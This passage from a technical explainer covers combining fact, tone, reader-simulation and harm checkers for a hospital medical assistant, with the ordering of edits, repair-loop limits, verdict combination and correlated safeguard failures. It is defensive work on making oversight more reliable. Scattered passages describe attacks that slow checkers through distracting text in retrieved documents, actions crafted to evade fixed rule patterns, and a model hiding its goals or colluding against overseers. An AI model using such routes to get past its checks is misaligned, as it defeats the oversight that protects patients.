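| Testing all the checkers together | Hospital's head of digital services |

The last row is the easiest to leave out because no module's owner has a reason to include it, but it is the only row that covers the faults Neumann and Singh describe. The person responsible can do the job only if suppliers give notice before changing a model or classifier, so the hospital should ask for that notice in its written agreements with them.

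## Order, conflict and repair when several checkers act on one answer

An answer that has passed a check can fail it after another module edits the text. In the ibuprofen example, the corrected reply advises the patient to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking the drug, and it passes the fact check. The tone module then softens the advice to "do mention it to your pharmacist some time", and 36 of the 100 simulated readers take this as permission to use ibuprofen without asking anyone.

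If the orchestrator sends the reply back for repair, the rewriter may restore the warning and the tone module may soften it again. The system therefore needs rules for what order the modules run in, when to stop making repairs, and what to do when modules disagree.

### How often edits do damage

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured this kind of damage in long research reports. Five research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, each revised a first draft in response to feedback. They made over 90% of the requested changes, but each agent also weakened or lost 16% to 28% of the points its first draft had covered, averaged over three kinds of feedback.

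Format requests, such as adding bullet points, are the closest to a tone edit. They should not have affected the content, but 14% to 28% of the covered points got worse. Neither more careful instructions nor a separate revising agent solved the problem.

Even a much lower rate of damage from revision would matter in short medical replies, because a short reply may contain only one sentence that protects the patient. A short reply does have less content to damage than a long report, and newer models may revise more carefully. Some of the apparent damage may also be grading error, because a language model graded both versions.

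Edits can also add information that wasn't in the original. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had models rewrite patients' accounts of their illness in a clinical style. In two sets of accounts, 34% of the rewrites stated an age that the patient hadn't given. In one set, 29% of the rewrites added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose, as did 19% in the other.

Developers often deal with this by giving the model instructions. The science-writing system in *CWF* (2026) tells its rewriter to add no new facts, and *MAVEN* (2026) tells its final copy editor to improve the prose without altering any facts or logic. Such instructions are worth including, but the system still has to check the result. In MAVEN, the copy editor works after a judge model has accepted the draft, so the judge's verdict doesn't cover the final wording.

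### Edit first, gate last

A checker's verdict applies only to the text it received, so any check that decides whether an answer goes out must run after the last module that can change the answer. The simplest way to ensure this is to finish all editing and then run every gate (a check that can pass or stop an answer but not alter it) on the same final text.

Factual corrections should come before edits to tone. A correction often adds a blunt sentence that needs smoothing, and the tone module needs the evidence behind the correction to set how certain the answer sounds.

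When a gate fails and the answer goes back for repair, the orchestrator has to rerun the checks that the new edit could affect:

| Edit | Check again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a claim | Facts, tone, simulated readers | The new sentence may be wrong, blunt or confusing |
| Soften the tone | Facts, simulated readers | The edit may weaken a warning or add a claim |
| Simplify the wording | Facts, tone, simulated readers | The edit may drop an exception or sound condescending |
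| Replace a patient's name by a fixed rule | Nothing, if the rule can't touch other text | The advice stays the same |

The harm classifier is usually fast enough to run on every version.

A recheck can fail a sentence even though its meaning hasn't changed. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models rewrote claims in styles such as a more cautious tone, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The rewriting changed the fact checker's scores, although human annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon. If a sentence passes before a tone edit and fails afterwards, the orchestrator should compare the two versions before requesting another rewrite.

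Smaller edits leave less to recheck. *StepWrite* (2025) describes a tool that drafts text from a user's spoken answers. Its fact checker compares the draft with those answers and reports each problem along with the relevant answer. A second module rewrites only the faulty passages and keeps the tone. The tool repeats these steps until the fact checker finds no more problems or the tool reaches a limit, which is ten passes by default.

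The hospital could go further and lock the sentence "Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen", so the tone module can edit only the text around it. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, suggest a similar lock for computer code, though they haven't tested it.

### When to stop repairing

The most detailed measurements of repair loops come from studies of code, because a program can test every version. Agyekum and Santos studied models that wrote configuration files for cloud services. A program tested each file against security rules and returned any errors to the model, which then tried again, for up to five rounds.

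In 24.8% of repair steps, a rule that passed before the repair failed after it. This figure is too high, because one rule can apply to several parts of a file and may already have been failing for one of them. A stricter count, which requires the rule to pass everywhere before the repair and fail everywhere after it, gives 5.2%. That is probably too low, because it misses, for example, a repair that removes encryption from one of two storage areas.

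Repairs that broke a rule changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other repairs, which is another reason to prefer small edits. The average share of rules passed rose from 73.2% in the first version to 83.1% after three rounds. There was little left to gain after that, with averages of 83.4% after four rounds and 82.6% after five. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three. The drop after the fifth round is only weak evidence of damage, because files that pass every rule leave the loop, so later averages cover harder cases.

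In a similar experiment, *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) allowed four attempts. Repair raised GPT-4o's success rate from 70.4% to 84.4% and the average time from 60 to 98 seconds. One or two attempts were enough for 83% of tasks, while 16% used all four. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly revises its own answers, the gains level off after the first pass, and recommends spending the effort on outside verification instead. Both code studies used older models, so current ones may repair more faults. A low limit on attempts is still reasonable, because tasks tended to succeed early or not at all.

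A long loop also gives a bad answer more chances to slip through. Suppose a gate misses 10% of bad answers and the rewriter keeps changing the wording without fixing the fault. If the gate's errors on the different versions are independent, the chance that one gets through in three attempts is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

The errors won't be fully independent, but the effect of rewording on fact-check scores suggests that they won't be identical either.

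For the ibuprofen question, two or three rounds should be enough. After that, the system needs a fallback, ideally a reply that a pharmacist approved in advance, such as "Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen with lisinopril." The system could also return an earlier version, but only one that passed every gate. If it has neither, it should send the question to a person.

### Combining the verdicts

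Even when every gate receives the same text, the verdicts may conflict. Suppose the fact checker overlooks the words "a little" in the softened ibuprofen reply and gives it a score of 1. The tone checker also gives it 1, and the simulated readers give it 0.64, because 36% misread it. The hospital allows at most 10% to misread a reply. Four common rules then lead to different results:

| Rule | Result for the softened reply | Main weakness |
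|---|---|---|
| Any checker may veto | Stopped, because too many readers misread it | False alarms accumulate |
| Weighted average, pass at 0.80 | Passed, with 0.89 | Good scores can hide a serious fault |
| Fixed priority, facts first | Passed, because the fact check passed | A serious finding can lose to a higher-ranked checker |
| A judge model decides | Depends on the judge | Another model that may be slow or wrong |

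The average here gives facts a weight of 0.4 and tone and audience 0.3 each. Of two other answers, answer A reads beautifully but half its claims are wrong, while answer B is accurate but stiff and rather hard to follow.

A: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.80

B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.76

Answer A, which contains the false claims, has the higher average. Giving facts more weight can put B ahead of A, but another answer with a low fact score can still beat B. If facts have weight w and the other two scores share the rest, A scores 1 − 0.5w and B scores 0.6 + 0.4w, so B wins once w exceeds about 0.44. At w = 0.5, B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.75, but an answer with a fact score of 0.7 and perfect scores for tone and audience would score 0.85. The remedy is to set a minimum for each score and use the average only to choose among answers that meet all the minimums.

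Summed scores can also miss a dangerous error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing safeguard, into answers to medical questions. They scored both versions with the same rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. The most common result was an identical total. On HealthBench, a widely used medical test, the rubrics scored 0.60 at ranking the original above the altered answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet clinicians reviewed a sample and, in 80% of their reviews, judged the error serious enough to change the diagnosis or treatment.

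The addition is only part of the problem. Farrow and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is coverage, because often no criterion concerned the altered fact. They also checked individual claims against web searches for 380 pairs with tied scores. This flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the altered answers, but it also flagged something in 55.3% of the originals. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors. Even so, a hospital that let its fact checker veto every unsupported claim could block more than half its answers. Reserving the veto for contradicted claims would be better.

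Fixed priority works well for conflicting edits. If the fact checker requires a warning that the tone module would remove, the warning should stay. Fixed priority works badly for deciding whether to release an answer, because the order of the checkers doesn't reflect how serious each finding is. If a pass from the fact checker settles the matter, the hospital will send out the three true sentences that together sound like a yes. If the fact checker's flags come first, a doubtful claim about how to store ibuprofen will take precedence over a warning that half the readers misunderstand.

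An answer can contain the right warning and still be unsafe. *MedPRESS* (2026), which tests how models respond to pressure from patients, found that many unsafe answers mentioned a risk or recommended professional care but still gave the user a way to go ahead. A fact checker could confirm the warning in such an answer. A system that ranked the fact checker above the simulated readers would then ignore the only checker likely to find the fault.

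A judge model can take into account the reasons for each verdict. For example, it could identify that a detector flagged "Ask a pharmacist" only because the sentence contains health advice. But it adds another model call, and well-written text may sway its decision as it would a reader's. The judge in MAVEN returns a revised draft along with its decision, so it also approves its own edits. A safer arrangement would let a judge settle minor disagreements but not overrule a serious veto.

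A veto can lead to actions other than refusal. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents in which each violation leads to one of four actions: allow, reflect, confirm or block. "Reflect" gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, and "confirm" asks the user. When the guards disagree, the system takes the most restrictive action without using a model to arbitrate.

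MAS-Guard reduced the share of successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra from 27.1% to 4.8%, averaged over six sets of tests. Checks around each agent's own actions reduced it to 7.8% by themselves, and the rest of the reduction came mainly from a model that checked the messages between agents. The agents' performance on harmless tasks stayed within the margin the researchers had set, which shows that a system with vetoes can remain useful. The experiments removed groups of guards but kept the rule for combining them, so they don't show that the rule is better than averaging the guards' results or using a judge.

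### How false alarms accumulate

If four checkers can each veto an answer, and each flags 1% of good answers independently, the share of good answers that at least one flags is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

If four checkers each wrongly flag 1% of good answers, and their errors are independent, a hospital with 100,000 good answers a day would stop about 3,900 of them, compared with 1,000 for a single checker. Ten such checkers would stop 9.6%. If all four checkers flagged the same good answers, the combined rate would stay at 1%, and if they never flagged the same one, it would be 4%. Real checkers fall somewhere between, so a developer has to measure the rate for the assembled system.

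One poor checker can dominate the total false-alarm rate. If four checkers err independently, three with 1% false-alarm rates and one with 10% would together flag 12.7% of good answers. To keep the total at 1%, each of the four would need a rate of about 0.25%, which means raising their thresholds and missing more unsafe answers.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) tests a small guard model that labels a request as safe or unsafe, names any categories of harm and identifies any jailbreak method. The paper compares using the safe-or-unsafe label alone with rules that also let the other labels veto a request. The table gives F1 scores for two of the five test sets and the average of all five.

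| Rule | OpenAI Moderation | SimpleSafetyTests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-or-unsafe label only | 73.0 | 93.4 | 87.0 |
| Plus veto for harm categories | 69.0 | 97.7 | 87.7 |
| Plus vetoes for harm categories and jailbreaks | 66.9 | 98.7 | 87.3 |

The extra vetoes caught more of the plainly harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests. On OpenAI's set, which has more borderline cases, they raised so many false alarms that the score fell by 6.1 points, and the average hardly changed. Zaratiana and colleagues adopted the rule in the middle row because it had the best average, but they used the same tests to choose it, so its lead of 0.7 points may not hold on others.

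A system can limit the accumulation of false alarms by running only the relevant checkers, as the router built by Mo and colleagues does. It can also reserve vetoes for serious findings and respond to milder ones with an edit. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary edit instead of a refusal, although any edit could itself damage the answer.

### Delay and timeouts

If checkers run one after another, their delays add up. If they run at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest:

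serial delay = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

parallel delay = the largest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ

Kumar and colleagues measured average delays of 0.05 seconds for their own company's guard, 1.3 for GPT-4o with detailed instructions, 1.5 for Llama Guard and 7.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning. Running all four would take 10.7 seconds in series and 7.9 in parallel. Without Claude, it would take 2.9 seconds in series and 1.5 in parallel, so removing one slow checker helps more here than running them all in parallel. Running checkers in series does allow the later ones to be skipped after an early veto, but this seldom matters when most answers are good.

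Edits have to run in series because each one starts from the text the last one produced. Suppose the factual correction takes 4 seconds and the tone edit takes 2. The gates then run in parallel, taking 3 seconds for facts, 2 for a simulated reader and 0.05 for harm, so together they add only the 3 seconds of the slowest gate. One round takes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 seconds, and three rounds take 27. Few patients would wait that long, so a live system may have time for only one round of repair.

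Using one model for several checks also saves time. GLiGuard produces all its labels in one pass, which takes 26 milliseconds for a short text, compared with 426 for the larger version of Qwen3Guard. A single pass suits checks for related kinds of harm, but a fact checker still has to wait for its evidence.

Late verdicts accumulate in the same way as false alarms. If each of four checkers independently misses its deadline 1% of the time, 3.9% of answers will be missing at least one verdict. The orchestrator should never count a missing verdict as a pass, but the right response depends on the checker:

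| Late module | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| Harm classifier | Try once more, then withhold the answer |
| Fact checker | Send the approved fallback reply |
| Tone module | Leave the tone as it is, and run the gates on that version |
| Simulated readers | Send the fallback for high-risk questions; otherwise send the answer and review it later |

Attackers may be able to cause delays. In one test that Kachuee and colleagues used, attackers hid distracting text in retrieved documents to make a model reason for longer. Unguarded GPT-5.6-Terra used at least twice as many reasoning tokens as usual in 34.5% of attempts. The attack targeted the agent, but it might also work against a checker that reasons at length. If the system released unchecked answers after a timeout, an attacker could bypass the checker by slowing it down.

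### Safety against usefulness

Kumar and colleagues tested their "no free lunch" hypothesis, that reducing misses always has a drawback, on guards available in early 2025. The table gives some of the guards' F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on harmless requests that look harmful and on a collection of jailbreaks.

| Guard | Harmless requests | Jailbreaks | Delay on attacks (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
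| Azure Content Safety | 100.0 | 16.2 | 0.07 |
| Enkrypt AI | 92.0 | 84.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 97.5 | 81.9 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 96.2 | 90.9 | 1.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed instructions | 86.7 | 92.7 | 4.49 |
| Mistral Large, step-by-step reasoning | 82.5 | 84.2 | 8.69 |

Some of the results fit the hypothesis. Of the guards in the table, Azure did best on harmless requests and worst on jailbreaks, while Claude did best on jailbreaks and second worst on harmless requests. But the loss of usefulness and speed that came with more safety varied a great deal. Detailed instructions raised GPT-4o's score on jailbreaks by 9 points, lowered its score on harmless requests by only 1.3, and added less than half a second of delay. Mistral with reasoning was worse than GPT-4o with detailed instructions in every column, so switching from Mistral to GPT-4o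 would improve safety, usefulness and speed. Enkrypt's own researchers ran the tests, so its strong results warrant some caution.

Newer work also provides evidence that the amount of usefulness an agent loses when a safeguard is added depends on the safeguard's design. In tests run by MAS-Guard's own developers, a rival called ToolSafe reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra to 10.6% but made the agent less useful on harmless tasks. MAS-Guard reduced the rate further without that loss.

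Amer and colleagues proved that, in cases where every guard must make infinitely many errors, a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. They add that withholding permitted information can stop people from recognising a danger. For example, a patient who gets no answer about ibuprofen won't learn about the risk to their kidneys.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a public index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, giving more weight to the refusals. The index tests commercial models through their makers' own services, so the results can include the effect of the makers' filters, but it tests open models without any safety classifiers. It does not measure factual accuracy or how readers understand an answer.

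### Systems that combine several checks

*Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) describes Wildflare GuardRail, an early attempt to join detection and repair. The system rejects unsafe requests, adds relevant documents to the rest and passes them to the language model. A detector then checks the answer for hallucinations and explains any it finds, and a repair model uses the explanation to correct the text. Simple programs can make other changes, such as adding a warning about unsafe links.

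Han and colleagues tested the modules separately:

| Module | Result |
|---|---|
| Hallucination detector | 78% accuracy |
| Repair model | Fixed 80.7% of hallucinated answers |
| Link checker | Found every link, and judged 83.3% correctly as safe or unsafe |

The paper's abstract reports 100% accuracy for dealing with malicious links, but that figure is for finding links, not judging them. The paper gives no result for the whole pipeline. If the detector catches 78% of hallucinated answers and the repair model fixes 80.7% of those, the pipeline would correct about 63% of all hallucinated answers. This estimate is rough because accuracy also depends on how often the detector wrongly flags good answers, which the repair model might then damage.

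The order of the modules is also a problem. The paper describes no check after the repair, so a failed correction could go straight to the user. Running the hallucination detector again would be an obvious improvement. The system checks requests for safety before it adds documents. This avoids the changed verdicts that She and colleagues found when guards read retrieved text, but the check can't detect harmful instructions in the documents.

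*Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2025) describes MARA, a later system that comes closer to combining checks of fact, tone and audience. One of its three refiners corrects facts, another fits the answer to the user's profile, and the third keeps it consistent with the conversation. They can work one after another, or at the same time with another model merging their versions. In the final design, a planner chooses which refiners to use for each question and in what order.

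MARA's answers were better than unrefined answers and those of the other systems in the comparison. On conversations that needed both facts and a personal touch, they scored 2.83 out of 3 for being engaging, compared with 2.15 without refinement. But more refinement doesn't always help. On the same conversations, another system, in which models debate an answer, scored 34.7 out of 100 overall, compared with 56.7 for unrefined answers.

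A language model gave all these scores. MARA has no simulated readers to test how people would understand the result, and no final check that can block an answer after the last edit. A hospital using MARA for a medical assistant would have to add both.

Other systems combine similar checks differently. *CoWriter* (2026) uses one model to review audience, tone and whether the cited sources support the claims. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) generates explanations of fact checks in four styles for different readers, and a second model audits each one for accuracy and style. Neither uses a panel of simulated readers as a separate gate.

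No published study appears to combine separate fact, tone and audience checkers and measure how well the whole system works. Such a study would have to judge the final text that users receive, and compare the full system with versions that leave out one checker or combine the verdicts by a different rule.

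## Whether the checkers fail independently

Without such a study, developers have to estimate a combined system's protection from tests of its parts, usually by multiplying the miss rates. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad answers, multiplication predicts that both will miss only 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calculates in the same way that ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases.

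The calculation assumes that the methods fail independently, meaning that one method's failure does not make another's more likely. If all ten always failed on the same cases, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add nothing.

### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of bad cases that every checker in a stack lets through. For two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

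joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. At r = 0, the joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates. If each checker has a miss rate of 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% at r = 0, 4.6% at r = 0.4 and 10% at r = 1. At r = 0.4, the second checker therefore still removes more than half of the first one's misses, but it leaves over four times as many as it would if r were 0.

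The formula applies only when both checkers examine the same text. If a module edits the answer between the two checks, p₂ has to be measured on edited answers.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers tested this kind of assumption in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it. They then ran every program on the same million test inputs.

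The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, including programs from different universities. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

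*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this explanation, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee. In an invented example, 90% of bad answers are easy to catch and 10% are hard. Two checkers each miss 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group.

| | Easy | Hard | All bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad answers | 90% | 10% | 100% |
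| Each checker misses | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Both miss | 0.25% | 36% | 3.8% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the real rate is 3.8%. This happens when the same cases are hard for each checker, even if the checkers share no code or training data.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The 48 programs that passed a short screening test came from five coding tools and used three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many made the same geometry mistake, and changing the tool or the language did not prevent it.

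Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. Voting couldn't correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

### Model judges and fixed rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checkers for AI agents miss the same dangerous actions. The test used 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them were dangerous enough to block. Four language models judged each action, and so did a rule layer, a program that compares the action with 174 fixed text patterns. Yang also developed the rule layer.

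The table shows two pairs of checkers. The correlations follow from the published rates and the formula above.

| | Two model judges | Rule layer and one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates alone | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Correlation r | 0.43 | −0.02 |

The two judges both missed the same dangerous action almost five times as often as multiplying their individual miss rates predicts. For the rule layer and the judge, the rate of shared misses was close to the prediction, although the rule layer was the least accurate checker in the table.

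Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent checkers, all with the same typical miss rate, that would produce the measured joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two checkers is √(p₁p₂). For the two pairs,

two judges: n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

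rules and a judge: n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1

Two judges count as about 1.3 independent checkers. Three judges, all from Anthropic, counted as about 1.5. Using judges from different companies helped little, since a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek counted as 1.4 on the two sets of actions that DeepSeek's model judged. Jev and GPT-6 Astra also made many of the same errors when checking facts.

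The measure n adjusts for each checker's accuracy, so a stack can have a high n and still be unsafe. The rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions involving cloud services, which its patterns didn't cover. Even if its errors were fully independent of its partner's, it would still pass about half of the dangerous cloud actions its partner missed.

The results do not prove that rules and judges fail independently, either. Yang found no correlation between them but could not rule out a moderate one. Pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence on another team's collection of risky code, where every checker missed most cases. The tests also used fixed examples, whereas an attacker who knew the rules' patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

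A checker's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. When Yang gave the rule layer extra patterns for cloud services, the layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the stack as a whole did not catch any additional dangerous actions. The model judges had already caught nearly all the cases that the new patterns covered.

### Referrals and substituted models

Besides allowing or blocking an action, the judges could refer it to a person. Yang had no data on what people would do with these referrals, so the analysis counts them first as catches and then as misses. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges referred between 2 and 17. Five conclusions changed:

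| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Dangerous actions that it adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

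Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are only changes in degree. GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge under the first rule but an ordinary one under the second. The right rule for the hospital depends on whether anyone is there to read the referrals. A doubtful answer sent to a pharmacist at noon may count as a catch, but it is a miss if the system releases it at midnight because nobody is on duty.

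Yang also found that one judge was supposed to be Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the field in each call's record that names the model used. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one set and 32% in another, so a comparison between the sets was partly a comparison between models.

Before the test, Yang planned to analyse only batches from the more common version. This would have left just 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang dropped the plan and reported results for both versions. In a live system, a substitution could also turn two different checkers into copies of the same model without anyone noticing. A hospital can detect this by recording the model's name and version with every verdict.

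Yang later ran the three Claude judges again with fixed versions. Their individual miss rates changed considerably, but two judges still overlapped far more than a rule and a judge did. The overlap may therefore be more stable than any one checker's score.

### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The stack included a guard model, two probes, two simple filters, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a module that compares answers to several altered copies of a request. Because the model is old and weakly protected, the failure rates say little about current services. The study is more useful for showing that "failing together" can mean three different things:

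| Meaning | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weak subjects | The forbidden request, though its wording can differ for each safeguard | Can someone get past each safeguard on the same subjects? |
| Shared misses | The exact text | Do the safeguards miss the same text? |
| Failure of the stack | Nothing, because the test is of the complete system | How often does a harmful answer reach the user? |

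Only the second matches the joint-miss formula. Testers often measure the first and describe it as the second, as Alotaibi and Ahmed say they did in an earlier version of their work.

The safeguards tended to be weak on the same subjects, but much of this overlap arose because some forbidden requests were easier to get answered than others, even without safeguards. Correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the guard model, which blocked almost everything. When the researchers ran the same test twice with no safeguards, the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. After adjusting for how easily each subject's requests were answered without safeguards, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.59 to 0.17, which is weaker evidence of shared blind spots.

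The share due to difficulty varies with the test. It was 34% when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a model that refuses more readily, and 32% to 62% for Yang's judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The rest could come from a shared mechanism, but neither study could show that it does.

On identical texts, some pairs had a correlation of 1 because neither member blocked anything. One of the filters and one of the probes let through all 800 test texts, so both gave the same results as having no safeguard. Developers should include an unprotected model in such tests, or they may mistake inactive safeguards for correlated ones.

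Tests of the complete stack gave worse results than the separate tests implied:

| | Implied by separate tests | Measured in the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

The 47% is the share of forbidden requests on which all six safeguards had failed when tested separately, so it already accounts for overlap in the subjects they miss. The best single safeguard let through 65%. Based on the separate tests, the stack should have improved on that by 17 points, but it improved by only 7.

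The false refusals are more surprising. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard running alone. False refusals add up when any of several safeguards can block a request, and if the refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

The added instruction changed how the model responded to requests that the other module had already altered. Together they caused these extra refusals, which neither caused alone. An assistant that rewrites a draft between checks could have the same problem, because its final gates receive text that was never part of their separate tests.

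Even a single safeguard's miss rate depended on the test. The guard model let through 3% of harmful attempts in one series of tests and 19% in another, although the second series had far fewer attempts per request. Reports of a joint miss rate should therefore describe the test that produced it.

### Common causes

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by methods for making the AI model itself safe. They checked seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals during training, or several models cooperating against their overseers. They relied on argument and ran no experiments.

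Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training, and they turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail if the model hid its real goals, if its abilities grew too fast for its supervisors, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it.

Other combinations looked more promising, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers adjust a model's internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that at least one of the two methods withstands each condition on the list, except for a model that generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

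The analysis shows where to look for joint failures but can't measure how likely they are. Two methods may share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai call their conclusions exploratory and say that both lists are incomplete. Still, by their argument, a developer choosing a new safeguard may gain more from a less reliable method with different weaknesses than from a better version of one already in use.

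Ghanem lists the things that two AI modules can have in common. The table applies the list to the hospital's checkers, with invented examples.

| What the checkers share | How they could fail together |
|---|---|
| Training data | All of them learned the same outdated advice about a drug |
| Base model | All of them misread the same phrase |
| Safety training | All of them approve any answer that sounds cautious |
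| Tools and sources | All of them receive the wrong drug label |
| Method of checking | All of them estimate from patterns in text, and none looks up a fixed list |
| Standard | The hospital's own policy is wrong, and all of them apply it correctly |

Replacing one checker with another company's model addresses failures caused by shared safety training, but only some of those caused by a shared base model, because companies train on much of the same public text. A fixed list of drug interactions differs more from the other checker, though it covers only the interactions on the list. Changing the model doesn't fix a wrong policy, so a pharmacist has to review the policy.

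### Three checkers on one base model

The hospital might build its fact checker, tone checker and simulated readers by giving one language model three different sets of instructions. No published measurements cover this setup, so what follows is inferred from the studies above.

The softened ibuprofen reply tells the patient to "mention it to your pharmacist some time". A model trained on a lot of medical advice may misread this as the usual warning to ask before taking the drug. If that model fills all three checking roles, the fact checker marks the warning as present, the tone checker rates the caution as about right, and the simulated reader chooses to ask the pharmacist first. The three approvals are not separate evidence, because they all come from the same misreading.

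Suppose each checker misses 10% of replies like this one. If the misses were independent, all three would miss one in 1,000. If the checkers overlapped as much as Yang's three Claude judges, the joint miss rate would be

0.1^1.47 = 3.4%

or 34 in 1,000. The real figure could be lower, because Yang's judges all had the same task and the hospital's checkers have different ones. It could also be higher, because Yang's three judges were different models and the hospital's checkers are all the same one.

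Different tasks also limit the protection in another way. Multiplication works best when every checker has a good chance of catching the same fault, but the hospital divided the work so that each would look for something different. For a wrong dose in a clear and friendly reply, the fact checker might miss 20% of cases, the tone checker 95% and the simulated readers 90%. Even with independent misses, the joint rate would be

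0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 17%

The second and third checkers barely improve on the first. Several specialized checkers cover more kinds of fault than one checker does, but they may provide only one effective safeguard against each. If wrong doses are the most dangerous fault, the hospital would gain more from a second way of checking doses than from another reader panel.

A model that checks facts is therefore probably best paired with a checker that works differently, such as a program that looks up each pair of medicines in an interaction table and requires the approved warning. Anthropic's probe and external classifier likewise tend to make different mistakes. If the hospital needs several language models, different base models are worth trying, but it should measure how often they fail on the same cases rather than assume that a different supplier prevents this.

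Ghanem proposes a simple measure for a checker and the model whose work it checks:

ratio = miss rate on the model's own errors / miss rate on errors from elsewhere

Suppose the fact checker misses 30 of 100 errors that the assistant made and 15 of 100 that pharmacists inserted into good answers. It misses the assistant's errors twice as often, which suggests that it shares some of the assistant's blind spots. For a fair comparison, the two sets should be equally difficult, because errors inserted on purpose may be easier to spot than those a model makes naturally.

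### Testing the assembled system

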